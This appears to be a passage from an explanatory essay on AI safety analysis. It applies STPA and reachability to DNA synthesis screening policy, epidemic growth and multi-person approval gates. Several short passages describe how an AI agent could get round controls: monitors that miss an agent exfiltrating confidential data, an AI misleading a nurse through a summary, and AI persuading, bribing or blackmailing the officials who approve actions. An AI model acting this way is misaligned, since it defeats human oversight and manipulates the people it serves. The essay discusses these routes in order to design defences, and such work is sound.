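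Limiting a model's actions, like removing an actuator from a plant, fails when something else can produce the same effect. A model that cannot change a dose could still write a misleading summary that persuades a nurse to change it. The model's affordances therefore include the doctors and nurses who read its output.

### Unsafe control actions

Limits on affordances mainly defend against harmful actions, but catastrophes can also happen because someone fails to act. Analysts can use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for both. Nancy Leveson, whose systems approach to safety Tegmark and Omohundro recommend, developed it for complicated engineered systems that can fail even when every part works as intended.

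An STPA analysis begins with the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. The analysts then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, including managers and regulators, and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action in the diagram, they ask four questions:

1. Could it be dangerous to take the action?
2. Could it be dangerous not to take it?
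3. Could it be dangerous to take it too early, too late or in the wrong order?
4. Could it be dangerous to stop too soon or continue too long?

Each "yes" identifies an unsafe control action. The analysts then look for what might cause it, such as a late signal or a controller's incorrect model of the state of the process.

In 2025, Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published safety case for an AI agent that works inside the company that developed it. The feared loss was the agent sending out confidential information. An obvious precaution is a monitor that flags suspicious behaviour for a person to review. Such a system can still fail if the monitor doesn't flag a transfer, or if the reviewer sees the warning but leaves the agent running. Neither failure involves a new action by the agent. Mylius found that STPA could identify causes that less structured analysis might miss.

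The four questions complement the two kinds of reachability. Taking a dangerous action corresponds to a path into the dangerous set D, while failing to take a necessary one corresponds to leaving the viable set of states from which recovery is still possible. STPA does not need equations, so analysts can use it for an organisation or a regulatory system, but it gives no proof. If the diagram leaves out a controller, such as a contractor with a password, the analysts will not ask about it.

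### Screening DNA orders

DNA synthesis is a good test of these ideas because governments have started to put gates on it. Companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends, and benchtop synthesisers let laboratories make their own. Screening involves checking the customer's identity and comparing the order with *sequences of concern*, stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.

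*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes how a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 without adequately vetting the buyer. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, promoted screening, but for a long time it was largely voluntary. In 2024, a US government framework made screening a condition of federal research funding. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the US framework was to cover sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA, and later those of at least 50. In May 2025, an executive order gave the White House 90 days to revise or replace it.

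The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements, which fall on three groups:

| Who or what | Requirement | Main means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility |
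| Certified suppliers | Send every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a verified screener, check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years | Certification and government testing |
| Benchtop synthesisers from those suppliers | Refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised | The machine itself |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards, test the screeners and maintain the list of sequences of concern. According to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely attested to their own compliance.

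The rule for benchtop machines is the closest to a provable contract. A machine that will not run an unauthorised job removes a command from the admissible controls U, whatever its user wants. However, the policy relies on testing instead of proof, and it allows some offline use under conditions that NIST must verify. The rule for researchers penalises them for buying elsewhere but does not physically prevent it. Like the notice taped to the vent handle, it leaves the action available, though it adds a large fine. The threat of losing future research grants may be enough to deter a university, but it is unlikely to deter a terrorist.

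The requirements were not yet fully in force in late 2026. They take effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027.

#### Who and what the rules leave out

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25 percent of US human-pathogen research has no federal funding. This figure counts research rather than DNA orders, and most privately funded researchers have no wish to harm anyone, so it does not measure the size of the security gap. But a malicious buyer would probably not apply for federal money, and needs only one supplier that does not screen.

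*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, collects several specialists' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening, but is unsure whether NIST will have the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the rules to make misuse harder, although he finds some of their key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules cover only new synthesisers. They encourage manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in use, but do not require it. She adds that DNA can also be altered without synthesising it from scratch.

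Legislation could extend the rules to private buyers and would be harder for a future president to reverse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine two pending bills into one that covers every supplier and requires NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced the letter. The manufacturers have a commercial reason to support a universal rule, since their competitors can now save money by not screening.

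American law could still leave gaps abroad. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* divides countries into those with formal requirements, those that rely on guidance or voluntary standards, and those with neither. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but no country has to adopt it. Some examples show how uneven the rules are:

- Britain published guidance in October 2024 for all suppliers and users, including manufacturers of benchtop machines. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes its requirement that suppliers verify the customer's identity for every order.
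- France includes synthetic DNA in its lists of dangerous agents but has not told suppliers how to screen orders, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. In Singapore, the export controls cover synthetic DNA but the main domestic law lists only natural pathogens.
- The European Union has a proposed Biotech Act with a list of technologies and synthetic sequences to control, which its advisory committee, the EESC (2026), supports. In June 2026, national ministers were only beginning to discuss it, as Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reported.

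Cost need not be the main obstacle for suppliers in these countries. *Closing the implementation gap* mentions free, open-source screening software from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. Suppliers still have to pay staff to investigate flagged orders.

#### How well screening works

Even where suppliers screen, the software can miss a dangerous protein that AI tools have redesigned so that its DNA looks less like the known version. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four screening tools on short fragments of such redesigned sequences. All four had recently been updated to deal with AI designs. Two detected the fragments reliably without further changes, and the other two improved after an upgrade.

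These results are encouraging, partly because the developers could fix the weaknesses once someone found them. But they were measured on a set of test sequences, so, like the failure rates of learned value functions, they do not bound what a determined adversary could find. Horvitz also considers it urgent to develop methods that rely less on similarity to known sequences. The test covered only the software, not how carefully suppliers check their customers or follow up on an alarm.

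*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes targets for 2030. More than 80 percent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent should identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the second figure applied only to the suppliers that screen, about 72 percent of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. The sequence would remain reachable through the other 28 percent, since a buyer needs only one supplier that misses the order.

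The targets are still useful. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep bad actors from learning which suppliers might let an order through. A buyer would then have to guess, with a 72 percent risk of being caught at each attempt, and a report to the police could end the plan. This protection works by deterrence and detection, so it can prevent many attacks without making any of them impossible, and policymakers should describe it that way.

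STPA's four questions bring out other ways in which the system could fail:

| Question | Possible unsafe control action in DNA screening |
|---|---|
| Taking an action | A screener authorises a dangerous sequence |
| Not taking an action | A screener refuses a vaccine laboratory's urgent order, or a supplier does not report a suspicious one |
| Wrong time or order | Investigators receive a report after the DNA has arrived |
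| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | A supplier keeps its certification after its screening has stopped working |

Only the first and the last directly let dangerous DNA through. A designer who wanted only to make dangerous sequences unreachable would probably overlook the refused vaccine order. Monrad and colleagues guard against this by also aiming to make access cheap and easy for legitimate customers.

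### A complete list of actuators

Even if every synthesiser in the world refused dangerous jobs, an analyst could not conclude that nobody could cause a pandemic without also knowing that there was no other way to do it. Let U be the admissible controls on the analyst's list and U* the controls that really exist. If the list is incomplete, U is a subset of U*, and by monotonicity R(X₀, T, U) may be smaller than the true reachable set, R(X₀, T, U*). An outer approximation of R(X₀, T, U) can then miss states in the true set, so the analyst can wrongly conclude that a catastrophe is unreachable even if the computation is perfect.

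Most of the simplifications in earlier sections erred in the safe direction by overestimating the reachable set, for example by enclosing it in an ellipsoid or ignoring which facts a software tool deletes. Leaving out an actuator underestimates the set, so an analyst who is unsure whether something belongs on the list of actuators should include it, even if the list becomes too long to gate.

Companies can often check their own lists of actuators because they own the network and can block anything they did not approve. Nobody has that control over a society's actuators. Old machines change hands and new methods appear, so a list that was complete when an analyst made it could be out of date a year later. A government may also have no record of a laboratory outside its jurisdiction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability*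 (2026) warns that regulators lack the awareness and enforcement capacity to keep up as technical barriers fall.

It also matters whether the harm grows by itself. If a catastrophe requires a large quantity of something, such as an explosive, gating 90 percent of the sources may put it out of reach, just as a cap on one pump limits the level in the two-tank example. An infectious disease can spread from a single source. In a very simple model, the number of new cases x in each generation of an outbreak becomes

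R₀(1 − c)x

where R₀ is the average number of people each patient infects without countermeasures and c is the fraction of infections that countermeasures prevent. If R₀ is 3 and society can prevent at most half of the infections, cases grow by at least half in each generation. Starting from 10 cases, they pass 1,000 in the twelfth generation. Starting from one, they do so in the eighteenth. Making the initial release ten times smaller therefore only buys six generations.

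If society can prevent 70 percent of infections, cases fall by a tenth in each generation and the outbreak dies out. The threshold is 1 − 1/R₀, or about 67 percent here. Vaccines and better hospitals can therefore make an outbreak recoverable after it has begun, which gates on synthesisers cannot do. They also help against natural pandemics, which do not involve synthesisers. Gronvall calls screening one tool among many for this reason, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

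Real epidemics are much less predictable than this model, because people change their behaviour and governments respond late. An estimate of how far an outbreak would spread after a release depends heavily on the model used, but a claim that a particular machine will not produce a particular sequence does not depend on epidemiology. Gates are therefore easiest to justify early in a chain of events, before the outcome depends on how people and governments respond.

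### People who can open the gate

Many gates open when a person approves an action. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that advanced AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail such people, and they warn that giving a small group control over a dangerous facility makes the group a target. They propose building precise conditions into hardware. This leaves fewer decisions to individuals when the facility is in use, but people still have to write the conditions, sign the certificates and repair the machines.

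An analyst can model people the same way as software tools. In the ordering example, closing the auto-approval route made payment unreachable without the manager's consent, and we assumed the agent had no way to produce that consent. If we add a tool called *persuade*, which requires only an email account and produces the manager's consent, payment becomes reachable again. For a DNA gate, the analyst would likewise add the employees who verify customers, the officials who maintain the list of sequences, and anyone in a certified laboratory who could run a job for somebody else.

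Assuming everyone is corruptible gives a valid outer approximation, but it is usually too pessimistic to help. Hardly any useful facility would pass, because somebody has to be able to operate it. It is more informative to find the smallest number of people whose cooperation would make the dangerous outcome reachable. If that number is one, preventing the outcome depends on a single person's honesty.

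Requiring several approvals raises the number of officials an attacker must win over. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of winning over any given official, a gate that needs one particular official's approval fails 10 percent of the time. A gate that needs approval from any three of five officials fails just under 1 percent of the time, provided they decide independently. But they may all rely on the same documents. If a forgery would fool all five in 5 percent of cases, the failure rate rises to nearly 6 percent. Giving the officials separate sources of information would help more than appointing a sixth official.

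A three-of-five rule also allows the action to proceed when two officials are ill or refuse without good reason, which matters if the action may be needed in an emergency. Requiring all five would protect better against bribery but would let any one official block the action.

The rules for changing the gate need the same protection as the gate. Tegmark and Omohundro propose "meta-contracts" for this, which could require a vote before anyone changes a provable contract. Without such a rule, one administrator might be able to add a signing key or remove a sequence from the list, and an attacker would then need to win over only that administrator instead of three officials.
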